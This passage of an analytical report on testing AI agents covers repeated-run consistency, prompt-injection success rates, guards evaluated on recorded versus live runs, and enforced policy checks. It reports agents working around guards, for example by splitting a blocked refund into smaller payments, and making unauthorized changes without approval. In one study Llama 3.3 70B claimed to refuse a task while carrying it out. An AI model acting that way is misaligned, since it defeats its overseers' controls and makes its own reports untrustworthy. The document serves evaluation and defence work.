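The newest models have a better record than any of these. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times and used the results to estimate the chance that a model gets all four variants in a family right on four tries each, or 16 out of 16.

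The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, they got all 16 answers right for 86% of families.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct at low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
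| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 32.4% |

The first two columns show results at the highest effort setting tested, which lets a model reason for longer. The last column matters to anyone watching a demonstration, because a vendor could record GPT-6.2 Astra at the highest effort and then run it at low effort to save money. Its single-try score would fall by only three points, to 94.9%, but the share of families it gets entirely right would fall by 18 points.

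The selection of questions makes these scores hard to apply to everyday use. Kelly and colleagues chose them in four steps:

1. They wrote original questions and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.
2. They wrote variants of each and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it in the same way.
3. Four people tried each original question, without tools, and a family stayed in only if at least three of them got it right.
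4. Reviewers removed families with ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, which left 136 of the 315 they had started with.

The first two steps discard every question that all the models on the panel reliably got right, which probably includes most simple questions people ask. A model is therefore likely to fail much more often on the exam than on ordinary simple questions, and Kelly and colleagues say that the exam doesn't represent everyday queries. The filter still lets in some questions that the panel models rarely fail. The five models had 20 tries at each original question between them, so a question that they failed only 2% of the time had about a one in three chance of getting in. And 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the questions were finished, so nobody chose the questions to make those particular models fail.

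On the original questions that survived, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked people to answer 16 times, so the exam doesn't show that people are more consistent than the models.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random across the questions, it would get all 16 answers right for only about 70% of families. It managed 92.4% because it tends to fail the same questions every time. It would be wrong on all four tries for about 2.1% of questions, roughly 11 of the 544, and have mixed results on only about 0.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 2.0% and 3.1%. Random failures therefore almost disappeared in the newer model while consistent ones stayed about the same, the reverse of what happened between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench.

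Constant failures are also surprisingly narrow. Among the top 12 models, a model that failed anything in a family usually failed only one of the four questions. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models gave wrong answers on the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three variants combined. A vendor who demonstrated one of those three would have seen no sign of the problem with the fourth.

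About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. The exam involves no tools or actions, so it can't measure how well an agent follows rules. But a refund agent that judges damage from customers' photographs relies on reading images, which is the models' weakest skill.

### Attackers who need only one success

Customers don't usually look for an agent's weak points, but attackers do, and they can keep trying until something works. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The relevant measure is the attacker's pass@k, as it was for the customer who kept asking for an unapproved refund.

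Anthropic reported such figures in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. VentureBeat summarizes the results for an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface:

| Attempts | Attack success without safeguards | Attack success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | – |
| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

If a vendor had recorded one attack on this agent without safeguards, there would have been an 82% chance that the recording showed the agent resisting. Even with safeguards on, an attacker with 200 attempts would have had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

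The success rate rose from 17.8% to 78.6%, more slowly than it would have if every attempt had the same independent chance. In that case, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always would. Some of the attacks must therefore have been much harder than others. Raising a single-attempt rate to a power would exaggerate the danger here, just as it exaggerates how often an agent fails at τ-bench.

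Results depend on the setting as much as on the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards.

Later models are harder to attack. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result at the time on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Lower attack success rates also help against persistent attackers, but less than the single-attempt figure suggests. If the chance of success per attempt falls from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts works falls only from nearly 100% to 87%.

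### Fewer failures, and less chance of seeing one

Vendors who expect the next model to be more reliable have a good deal of evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra got everything right in 92.4% of the exam's families, up from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Rule-breaking has declined too. On Princeton's dashboard, the least accurate agent broke a rule in 33% of runs and the most accurate in about 1%. Improvements this large prevent real harm, and a clean recording of a newer agent is more likely to be typical of its behavior.

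A demonstration is also less informative about an agent's failures when they are rarer. Suppose a vendor runs an agent on ten requests picked at random. If the agent breaks a rule 33% of the time, the vendor has a 98% chance of seeing at least one violation. If it does so 1% of the time, the chance is about 10%. Few shops would buy the first agent because almost any honest demonstration would expose it, but the second would usually pass.

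## Clinical and financial agents that repeat the verdict but not the actions

Accuracy, pass^k and outcome consistency are all based on whether each run passes or fails. But an agent can get the same verdict five times by doing five different things, and a control policy applies to what the agent does. Researchers have studied this by repeating identical tasks with agents that write to patient records and agents that investigate financial alerts, and comparing the actions across runs.

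### One patient, five runs

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reran tasks from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 physician-written tasks in which an agent works with a hospital's record system. They chose 50 tasks that can involve writing to a patient's record, such as recording a blood pressure, referring the patient to a surgeon, or prescribing magnesium if the last test result was low. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, each did every task five times at temperature 0.05 and five times at 0.7, for 1,000 runs in all. Each task's input was the same in every run.

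The researchers used two rules to decide whether orders were the same. The strict rule compares the address each order was sent to and the order's full contents. It ignores the sequence of the orders, and it counts a run without an order as different from a run with one.

The second rule covers only clinical content, meaning the codes, recorded values, drug and dose. It excludes runs without an order and the labels beside the codes, so an "Orthopaedic surgical referral" in one run and an "Orthopedic surgery referral" in another count as the same order if they have the same code.

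Tasks on which the agent never placed an order can't show a difference, so the table counts only the others.

| Number of tasks | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs (strict rule) | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| An order in some runs, none in others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
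| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Verdict differed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

At temperature 0.7, Llama's orders differed between runs on all 43 tasks where it placed any. On 28 of them, it changed a code, a recorded value, a drug or a dose. For example, across runs it recorded one patient's blood pressure as "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, and as either 118 or 77 under the code for diastolic pressure. In a magnesium task, one run prescribed a gram of the drug and another only recorded an observation.

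On 26 tasks, Llama placed an order in some runs but not in others. In 61 of the 72 runs without an order on these tasks, the agent simply declared that it had finished, so nothing in the transcript would alert a reader.

Sometimes the run without an order was the correct one, because many of the tasks call for an order only if a test result is low or out of date. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, counts only three original tasks that require a medication order. Llama placed orders on 15 of the 20 magnesium and potassium tasks, so at least 12 of those tasks required no order. If it placed these unneeded orders in only some of the five runs, a recording of one of the other runs would show it correctly ordering nothing.

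On 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs failed even though their orders differed, so the verdicts did not show the variation. A hospital would want to know whether its agent forgot an order or prescribed the wrong drug, because the two errors cause different harm and need different remedies.

However, the study doesn't show that an agent can pass every time while ordering different things. No agent passed all five runs of a task while changing what it ordered, and Llama passed only 18% of its runs at this temperature. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that they have shown agents failing inconsistently, and that they would need stronger models to show inconsistent success.

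They also do not claim that their rates generalize. Both models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed them to four bits per parameter to run them on a single consumer graphics card. When they reran Qwen at eight bits, its orders still differed between runs on the ten tasks where they had differed at four bits. At four bits, Qwen had sent orders to different addresses on eight of these tasks and left out the order in some runs on four. At eight bits, it no longer sent orders to different addresses, but it left out the order in some runs on all ten.

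### A reply that always reports success

An order sent to a different address may not be created. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this by sending an identical request to both addresses on the benchmark's own record server. The server created the order at the address meant for such requests but rejected it with an error at the general address.

The agents never saw that error. When an agent sends an order, MedAgentBench checks only that the text is in a valid data format. It then replies that the order succeeded, but doesn't pass the order on to the server. The agents sent 189 service requests, such as referrals, over the 1,000 runs, and afterwards the server held none.

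MedAgentBench's designers disclosed this and had a practical reason. The server takes about 90 seconds to start, and if orders changed the records, testers would have to reset it between runs. But Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this doesn't justify hiding rejections, because a rejected order leaves nothing to reset.

The canned reply didn't inflate the scores in this study, since none of the 251 passing runs had sent an order to an address that the server would reject. But it did keep the agent from reacting to a rejection. With a real server, the agent would have read the error message and might then have tried the right address, given up or sent the order twice, and the benchmark can't show which. A recording would also mislead viewers, who would see the agent place an order and the system confirm it, although no order exists.

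A benchmark can instead carry out the agent's orders, as *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) does. Each of its 100 tasks has its own record server, loaded with one patient's records. The agent's orders change those records, and a program then checks them for the right orders. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. These scores measure only outcomes, so they don't show whether two successful runs placed the same orders.

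### The same decision through different tools

Financial agents show a similar gap between decisions and actions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analyzes 2,957 runs of agents on two invented tasks. In one, the agent investigates a suspicious transaction and decides whether to dismiss it, investigate further or escalate it. In the other, it handles faulty data, such as a negative trade price, and decides whether to fix the record, quarantine it or escalate it. Khatchadourian calls the repeated runs "replays", but they are reruns because the model was live each time.

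The paper sets out several levels at which to compare two runs. The examples in the last column apply them to the refund agent.

| What is compared | What a difference can reveal | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The same case ends differently | One run grants the refund, another refuses it |
| Set of tools used | A tool appears in only one run | Only one run files an approval request |
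| Sequence of tools, with repeats | The order or number of calls changes | One run pays before it asks for approval, or pays twice |
| Tools and their arguments | The same tool gets different input | The payment is $520 instead of $480 |
| Tools, arguments and results | The same request gets a different answer | The database returns another price |

Two runs that match at one tool level also match at the simpler tool levels above it. The final decision is separate, because two runs can use the same tools and reach different decisions.

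On the faulty-data task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. On suspicious transactions, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B used the same sequence of tools in all eight runs on 92% of cases, but reached the same decision on only 86%. A tester who checked only the tools would have missed some of the changed decisions.

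In case DQ-001, Claude Sonnet 4 quarantined a record with a negative trade price in all three runs, but it called the tool that escalates a case to a human only in the first. In the other two, it searched earlier fixes a third time instead. A vendor who recorded the first run could present it as evidence that the agent brings in a person when the data look wrong.

However, some of the repeated decisions may be defaults rather than the agent's own. When the test software couldn't find a decision in the model's output, it recorded "quarantine" for this task. The software also allowed only five turns, and each of the three DQ-001 runs contains exactly five tool calls, so the agent may have run out of turns before deciding. Defaults and real decisions look the same in the logs. Across the whole task, "quarantine" was Claude Sonnet 4's most common decision on 49 of the 50 cases, so defaults could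 account for part of the 84%.

A later test avoided this problem by excluding runs without a readable decision. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran two newer models three times on each of 100 cases in July 2026. The table shows the share of each case's runs that matched the most common version, averaged across cases. With three runs, this share can't fall below 33%.

| Model | Decision | Sequence of tools | Tools, arguments and results |
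|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95% | 69% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 67% | 45% |

The default therefore doesn't fully explain the gap. But the last column exaggerates how much the agents' behavior varied, because it counts any change of wording as a difference, including a rephrased explanation to the person who receives an escalated case.

### When recorded replies stop fitting

Testers often want to rerun an agent without giving it access to real systems. A simple way is to save the tools' replies from one run and feed them to the next in the same order. Khatchadourian warns that this list of replies isn't enough if the agent sends the tools a different request.

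In one of the July 2026 cases, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and decided to escalate each time. In the first run, its search for earlier fixes found nothing. In the other two, it used a different search term and found an entry on 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. If a tester had fed the first run's replies to the second run, the agent would have received a false reply that its search had no match, and everything it did afterward would have been based on that reply.

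The test software needs a rule for requests that aren't in the recording. It can stop at the first one, as ActiveGraph's strict mode does, but then the test ends as soon as the agent does something new. A more useful method is to run working copies of the tools on a snapshot of the data, so that any request gets the answer it would have received. If the tools can change the data, the tester must reset it before each run.

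This is a particular problem for demonstrations of controls. Suppose the refund vendor's recording contains the reply "payment blocked" to the agent's $740 request. If the agent requests $400 in a later run and receives the same saved reply, the control will seem to have stopped a payment that it would have allowed.

### How to compare studies with different numbers of runs

Llama's orders differed on all 43 clinical tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4's sequence of tools changed on 74% of the faulty-data cases. These figures aren't comparable, partly because the clinical study ran each task five times and the financial study three times. Both figures include every task on which the agent diverged at least once, so more runs can raise them but not lower them.

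Let pᵢ be the probability that a run produces version i of the agent's actions. If runs are independent, the chance that k runs diverge at least once is:

1 − Σᵢ pᵢᵏ

Pairwise disagreement avoids this problem. The tester compares every pair of runs of a task and calculates the share of pairs that differ. If four out of five runs match and one doesn't, four of the ten pairs differ, so the disagreement is 40%. On average, the result is the chance that any two runs differ:

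1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

The number of runs, k, doesn't appear in this formula. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't push it up or down. For an agent that does one thing 90% of the time and another thing 10% of the time, the two measures are:

| Runs | Chance of diverging at least once | Expected pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 27% | 18% |
| 5 | 41% | 18% |
| 8 | 57% | 18% |
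| 20 | 88% | 18% |

On the faulty-data task, Claude Sonnet 4's sequence of tools changed at least once on 74% of cases and GPT-OSS 20B's on 26%, a ratio of about three to one. But GPT-OSS had eight runs per case and Claude Sonnet 4 had only three, so this ratio understates the gap. The figures in Khatchadourian's two papers imply a pairwise disagreement of about 57% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6.5% for GPT-OSS, a ratio of nearly nine to one. Neither ratio shows which model is inherently steadier, because GPT-OSS ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed and Claude Sonnet 4 ran at its provider's default setting.

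Even with the same number of runs, the choice of measure changes how consistent a system looks. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge compared evaluations three times. All three verdicts agreed in 76.3% of cases, but pairs of verdicts agreed 84.2% of the time on average.

In the clinical study, Llama's pairwise disagreement was 78% at temperature 0.7 and 33% at 0.05, and Qwen's was 29% and 8%. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that other clinical benchmarks report pairwise disagreement. It still depends partly on the number of runs, because with more runs a tester will find more tasks on which the agent only rarely places an order, and those tasks then enter the average.

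Pairwise disagreement and the formula pᵏ both assume that one run doesn't affect the next. This is true of MedAgentBench because it never saves an order.

Like the hashes of the robot's logs, pairwise disagreement shows only whether runs differ, not whether any of them breaks a rule.

### Which differences matter to a control

Most variation between runs may be harmless. Yagubyan's study of 1,140 traces, which found that tools varied less than their arguments, also scored every run for correctness. Yagubyan measured the similarity of two tool sequences by counting the calls to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. When a model's sequences on a task were at least 90% similar, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar. Variation in the arguments had no clear relationship with correctness.

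Part of that result follows from the scoring. A run counted as correct only if the agent used every required tool, so leaving one out made the run wrong and also made the sequences less similar. The scoring also checked the most important arguments. When the task was to tell Alice that a meeting had moved to 3 p.m., the agent had to write to Alice's address and mention the time, but it could word the rest freely. The finding that varying arguments are mostly harmless therefore applies mainly to details the scoring didn't check.

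In Llama's clinical orders, a changed argument could mean a different drug or dose. The scoring also had no criterion for extra calls, even ones a control policy might forbid, such as a second email to the wrong person.

A difference between runs matters for a control policy if it can change whether the agent follows the rule. The order in which the refund agent checks the delivery date and the price doesn't affect the $500 limit. But if the agent requests approval in one run and skips that step in the next, it may break the rule even though the customer gets the same refund.

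*DFAH-Bench* gives a sense of how common each kind of difference is. In older runs by eight models, Khatchadourian found 122 cases in which the decision never changed but the sequence of tools did:

- In 17 cases, only the order of the calls changed.
- In 58, the agent used the same tools but called some of them more often in some runs.
- In 47, the set of tools changed. In 36 of these, the tool that came and went was one that takes an action or serves as a control, such as applying a fix or escalating to a human.

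Up to 75 of the 122 cases could therefore be harmless. But tool names alone aren't enough to tell whether a case is harmless, since a repeated lookup takes a little time while a repeated refund costs the shop money. The records also don't show which of the missing calls the agent was required to make.

The order of calls also matters when one of them is a permission. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care. The software checked each action when the agent took it, so the agent had to get the patient's consent before sharing any records. Of 921 runs that achieved everything the patient needed, 254 broke a procedural rule, and 164 of those lacked a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 reached all the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%.

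An agent can also skip a required step every time. In a small reconciliation test in *DFAH-Bench*, the rule was to escalate any discrepancy of at least 1,000 cents. In all three runs, Granite 4.1 3B, a small IBM model, chose to investigate a 2,000-cent discrepancy instead of escalating it. Its decisions and tool calls matched across the runs, so a consistency test would not have detected the error.

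When an agent skips an approval only occasionally, a single recording will usually miss it. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave agents a task in which they had to wait for a review board to approve a change to a company's IT systems. Claude Opus 4.6 made an unauthorized change in 5 of 32 identical runs, and in at least four of those it altered the status of the change awaiting approval. At that rate, a single recorded run would have an 84% chance of showing correct behavior, and a tester would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation.

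Because Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would occur in some runs and not in others, these figures don't measure how often agents skip approvals in ordinary work. They do show that a verdict can be a poor guide to an agent's actions. On the same task, three other models made unauthorized changes in 20 runs, and the benchmark's own check passed 18 of them. The check tested only whether the agent had reopened an incident and whether the pending change still had its original status, but in those 18 runs the agents had edited other parts of the records.

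The agent's own account can be wrong too. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B said it was refusing the task but made the unauthorized change anyway. Anyone who read only its final message would have thought the approval rule had worked in those runs. Khurdi found the violations by comparing the database before and after each run, and recommends checking for approval every time an agent tries to make a change.

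## Guards tested on recorded runs and in live runs

Khurdi recommends that a guard check for approval every time an agent tries to make a change. The cheapest way to test how well such a guard works is to feed it recorded runs. Nobody pays for new model calls, no money moves, and every guard faces exactly the same actions. But a guard is supposed to change what happens next, and a recording can't show what the agent would have done after the guard stepped in.

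### What happens after a block

Suppose the refund shop tests a new guard on a log from before it installed one. In one logged conversation, the agent paid out $740 without approval, the payment tool confirmed the refund, and the agent told the customer to expect the money. In the test, the guard blocks the payment and scores a point for catching a violation. But the rest of the log still follows from the payment having gone through, so it no longer matches what would have happened after the block.

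A live agent would read the guard's message and do something else. It might ask a manager for approval, give up, repeat the request with a different reason, or split the refund into payments of $400 and $340. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 requests a day, 4% of them reach a block, and the agent splits the refund after 5% of blocks. The agent would then get around the guard about twice a day, even though the guard catches every oversized payment on the log.

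A closed-loop test lets the guard's decisions affect what the agent does next, so these splits can happen. Developers of driverless cars have the same reason to make simulated traffic react to the car. The tools must also respond to what the agent does, because canned replies like the ones that hid rejected orders in the clinical study would again keep the guard's decisions from affecting the agent.

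### Guards that only end the run

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeMCP* that some guards may not need a closed loop. They use this argument to justify how they compared their guard with seven others. The guard, also called SafeMCP, runs on the server that supplies an agent's tools. It uses a language model to predict the result of each tool call and blocks calls that it expects to cause harm. It also hides tools from the agent that could become dangerous at the next step.

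One of the comparisons used ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model plays the part of the tools. Wang and colleagues tested the guards in two ways:

- Six of the guards either allow an action or end the run. For these, the researchers ran the agent on 144 tasks with no guard, had GPT-4o label each run as safe or unsafe, and then checked which runs each guard flagged.
- SafeMCP and RL-Guard ran live with the agent, because they change what it does next. RL-Guard makes the agent propose a new action whenever it objects to one.

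The argument for using logs is that ending a run cuts it off at that point and changes nothing before it. Let b be the step at which the agent breaks the rule in an unguarded run, and f the first step that the guard flags. With the guard switched on, the same run contains a violation only if b comes first:

V(guarded run) = 1 if b < f, and 0 otherwise

If the logs are an unselected sample of the agent's runs, cutting each one at f gives an unselected sample of guarded runs. So 1,000 logs are as good as 1,000 live runs for testing a guard that only ends runs, and the shop can reuse the same logs for every such guard it considers.

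This is correct, but few useful guards work that way. The refund control returns a message, and the agent carries on. When SafeMCP blocks a call, it also returns an error to the agent. Logs can't show how often the agent then finds another way to do the same thing.

Logs also contain only what the agent did in the recorded runs. About 84 of GPT-4o's 144 runs on ToolEmu were unsafe, but a kind of violation that occurs once in 1,000 runs has only a 13% chance of appearing in a set that size. It would be no more likely to appear in 144 new live runs, but a team that tests every guard on the same log never gets another chance to see it.

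Testers also have to check when each flag was raised. Wang and colleagues define their safety score as 1 minus the share of runs that were risky and unflagged. As written, this gives a guard the same credit for a flag raised after a payment has gone through as for one that stops the payment.

Completed work is harder to judge from logs. If a guard ends a run, the log shows the task as unfinished. But a customer who wanted a refund will probably start another conversation or phone the shop, and the log contains neither. Ending a run also can't add useful work, whereas redirecting the agent might. On PowerSeeking Bench, Wang and colleagues' live test, GPT-4o mini did what the testers wanted in 17% of runs without a guard and 35% with SafeMCP. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, which also rewards reporting an obstacle instead of getting around it. Two guards that only end runs raised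 the figure for a Gemini model from 12% to 22%.

### The same guards on fixed cases and with a live agent

A buyer could use fixed tests to choose a guard if those tests at least ranked guards correctly. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on both recorded and live runs, so the two rankings can be compared. The paper's own guard, also called StepGuard, is a small model that inspects every tool call before it runs. When it blocks a call, the agent gets a message that omits the guard's reasons, and then continues.

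In the fixed test, a guard reads a recorded history and one proposed tool call, then labels the call safe or unsafe. One set of 1,220 cases comes from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. For the live test, the researchers attached each guard to the same agent, which ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They tested the agent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks.

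| Guard | Accuracy on fixed AgentDojo cases | Live attack success, AgentDojo | Live attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.1% | 21.2% |
| StepGuard | 95.7% | 1.2% | 9.3% |
| TS-Guard | 91.7% | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 12.3% | 15.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 65.2% | 18.1% | 20.0% |

The four guards rank in the same order in every column, so a buyer who relied on the fixed test would have picked the best of them. But the buyer wouldn't have known how much it would help, since StepGuard prevented 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on AgentDojo but only 56% on AgentDyn.

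The match is also odd. Accuracy counts false alarms as well as missed attacks, and false alarms shouldn't help an attacker. The share of unsafe calls that a guard catches ought to be the better predictor. Zheng and colleagues don't report it for these cases, but their accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms) imply approximate values:

| Guard | Unsafe calls caught in fixed cases | Fall in live attack success, AgentDojo |
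|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 99% | 95% |
| ShieldAgent | 95% | 28% |
| TS-Guard | 73% | 75% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 51% |

The two columns are close for every guard except ShieldAgent. ShieldAgent caught 95% of the unsafe calls in the fixed cases, which should have cut attack success in live runs to about 1%, but attack success was 18.1%. It also flagged about 47% of the safe calls in the fixed cases, which should have made the agent nearly useless. Yet the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the agent completed fell only from 89.7% to 85.3%.

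Both results would make sense if the agent kept trying after a block until a call got through. ShieldAgent inspected an average of 5.86 calls per task, compared with 4.22 for StepGuard, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The live agent may instead have proposed calls unlike those in the fixed cases.

The ranking does not hold on AgentHarm, where the user's own request is malicious. The malicious score in this table measures how far the agent got with harmful tasks.

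| Guard | Accuracy on fixed AgentHarm cases | Live malicious score | Harmless tasks completed live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.8 | 70.9% |
| TS-Guard | 76.2% | 5.4 | 58.4% |
| StepGuard | 73.8% | 3.4 | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 14.0 | 67.3% |
| ShieldAgent | 56.4% | 1.3 | 18.7% |

ShieldAgent moves from last place to first, but only by also blocking most of the harmless work. On AgentHarm, the share of unsafe calls caught predicts the live order, although StepGuard and TS-Guard are close. Accuracy gives the wrong order there, although on AgentDojo it was the only one of the two measures that gave the right one.

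One possible reason is that a harmful task in AgentHarm takes several steps, so a persistent agent has to get past the guard several times, while an attacker who hides an instruction in an email may need only one tool call to succeed. A buyer who had only the scores from fixed transcripts wouldn't have known which of them to trust.

### What a recording has to cover

Replaying a recording can settle some questions about a changed control. *RagHarnessDebugger* (Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues, 2026) accepts a replay only if the recorded outputs cover everything the changed decision depends on. If the change calls for a model response that nobody recorded, the replay can't settle the question.

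Their system answers questions about nondisclosure agreements and then tries to correct its own answers. A model gives a first answer, two blind readers work without access to it, and an adjudicator chooses among the candidate answers. If the adjudicator picks a new answer that a blind reader objected to, a veto restores the first answer.

Dechtiar and colleagues checked whether the veto helped. The system records the adjudicator's choice before the veto acts, so they could see what the answer would have been without the veto, with no need to call a model. Across 800 runs, the veto stopped 40 changes from a right answer to a wrong one and 25 from a wrong answer to a right one, a net gain of 15 correct answers. On 748 runs with other contracts, it stopped 28 and 20, respectively.

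The refund transcript can answer a few questions of this kind:

| Change to the refund control | Does the recording cover the result? |
|---|---|
| End the run at the first blocked payment | Yes, because nothing changes before the $740 request |
| Also report blocked payments to the fraud team, without telling the agent | Yes, because the agent reads the same text as before |
| Raise the limit to $800 | No, because the payment now goes through and the recording has no reply from the payment tool |
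| Reword the message that follows a block | No, because the model continues from a different text |

Wang and colleagues used logs for the case in the first row. The shop probably cares most about the last row, because a better message might stop the agent from splitting refunds.

### A recorded start and a live ending

Where the recording runs out, a tester can fork the run at that point, as ActiveGraph allows, and let the model continue live. For the refund agent, this would work as follows:

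1. The shop picks conversations at random from those in which the control blocked a payment.
2. It restores the order database and the other tools to their state at that moment.
3. It gives the model everything up to and including the block, and lets it continue many times with the control still on.
4. It counts how many of the continuations break the rule.

The overall rate of violations that follow a block is then:

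Pr[block, then violation] = Pr[block] × Pr[violation | block]

With the figures from earlier in this section, a block followed by a split refund occurs in 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.2%, of runs. The shop can get the 4% block rate from its ordinary logs, and it needs live continuations only to estimate the 5% of blocks that are followed by a split refund. A thousand complete live runs would include about 40 blocks and two split refunds, too few for a useful estimate. A thousand live continuations from blocks would include about 50 split refunds.

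Testers should draw the continuations from many conversations, for the same reason they should prefer more tasks to more repeats. The method also misses violations that never involve a block. For example, an agent that asks for $400 and then $340 from the start won't appear in the sample.

Switching to a new model causes a further problem, because the recorded openings come from the old one. The new model might ask for approval before requesting any payment, and so rarely reach a block. Continuations would show how the new model behaves in situations the old model reached, and the shop would have to measure the 4% figure again.

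Zheng and colleagues use a similar design to make training data for StepGuard. Their software keeps the part of a run up to the risky action and generates new endings, but it instructs the model to refuse the action or find a safe alternative. The results are good examples of safe behavior, but they don't show how often an agent would behave that way without the instruction.

### A rule that holds whatever the model samples

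Live runs and continuations are both ways to measure the agent's behavior. A vendor could reply that some controls don't need this measurement, because if software checks every action and blocks any that would break the rule, the rule holds in every run, including runs no one has seen. This is the best answer to the criticism of recorded demonstrations, and it is correct for controls that meet those conditions.

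An improved refund control could keep a running total, S, of what the shop has paid out on each order. It would allow a payment of amount a only if S + a ≤ $500 or a manager's approval is on file. Since S starts at zero and the control checks every payment, the total can't exceed $500 without approval, regardless of how many payments the agent requests or in what order. The control would allow the $400 refund and block the $340 one.

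This argument holds whatever the model M does. In the notation of the live claim, V(τ) = 0 for every trajectory τ, so the violation rate is zero. No amount of sampling can establish this. The proof also covers hostile customers and future models. A buyer of such a control learns more by reading the rule and finding out where in the system the check runs than by watching the agent, live or recorded.

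Kaptein and colleagues give the general form of such a rule. Their policies consider the agent's identity, its path, the action it proposes, and a shared record of what other agents have done. The shared record matters if a customer returns the next day and talks to another agent, whose own path starts empty. They require a policy to be deterministic so that an auditor can reproduce each decision.

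The proof works only for enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing the check, and not for voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the check itself and may skip it.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *SOTERIA*. A language model first translates a company's policy into logical rules, and people check the translation. For each request, the agent writes a plan, and a program tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules before any tool runs. During the run, a monitor checks each proposed tool call against the rules and all the agent's earlier actions. For example, an airline agent can't cancel a reservation until it has confirmed that the customer hasn't already flown part of it.

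Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria had no violations, while each of the four alternatives had violations in at least 7% of tasks on every benchmark. Using GPT-5.4 mini, He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times, allowing Soteria fewer attempts at each plan. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the five runs.

| Control | Tasks without a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
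|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% ± 5.2 | 35.2% ± 5.9 |
| NeMo Guardrails (a language model judges each action) | 74.0% ± 6.3 | 37.6% ± 4.8 |
| AgentSpec (rules in code) | 91.2% ± 5.0 | 48.0% ± 2.0 |
| Soteria | 100% ± 0 | 50.8% ± 3.6 |

With Soteria, compliance was the same every time, but the share of tasks completed varied. One run is enough to illustrate the compliance, but a buyer would need many runs to learn how often the agent completes its tasks.

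This result depends on the monitor. In a separate test with the same model, checking plans in advance without the monitor still left 12 violations in 50 airline tasks, partly because the model didn't always follow its plan. Adding the monitor eliminated the violations.

Rules in code can help or hinder an agent's work. Soteria's rules did both with Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody could have predicted these effects from the rules alone. The model completed 64% of the airline tasks without a guard, some of them by breaking rules, and 88% with Soteria. On tasks involving files and documents, it completed 30.2% without a guard and 18.6% with Soteria, although only 11.6% of the unguarded attempts succeeded without violations.

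The scoring counts violations of the same formal rules that the monitor enforces, so a correctly programmed monitor has to score zero. The zero violations confirm only that the monitor was programmed correctly, much like the 1,800 correct permission checks in *AEROS*. They don't show whether the agent followed the airline's actual policy.

### Every route has to pass the check

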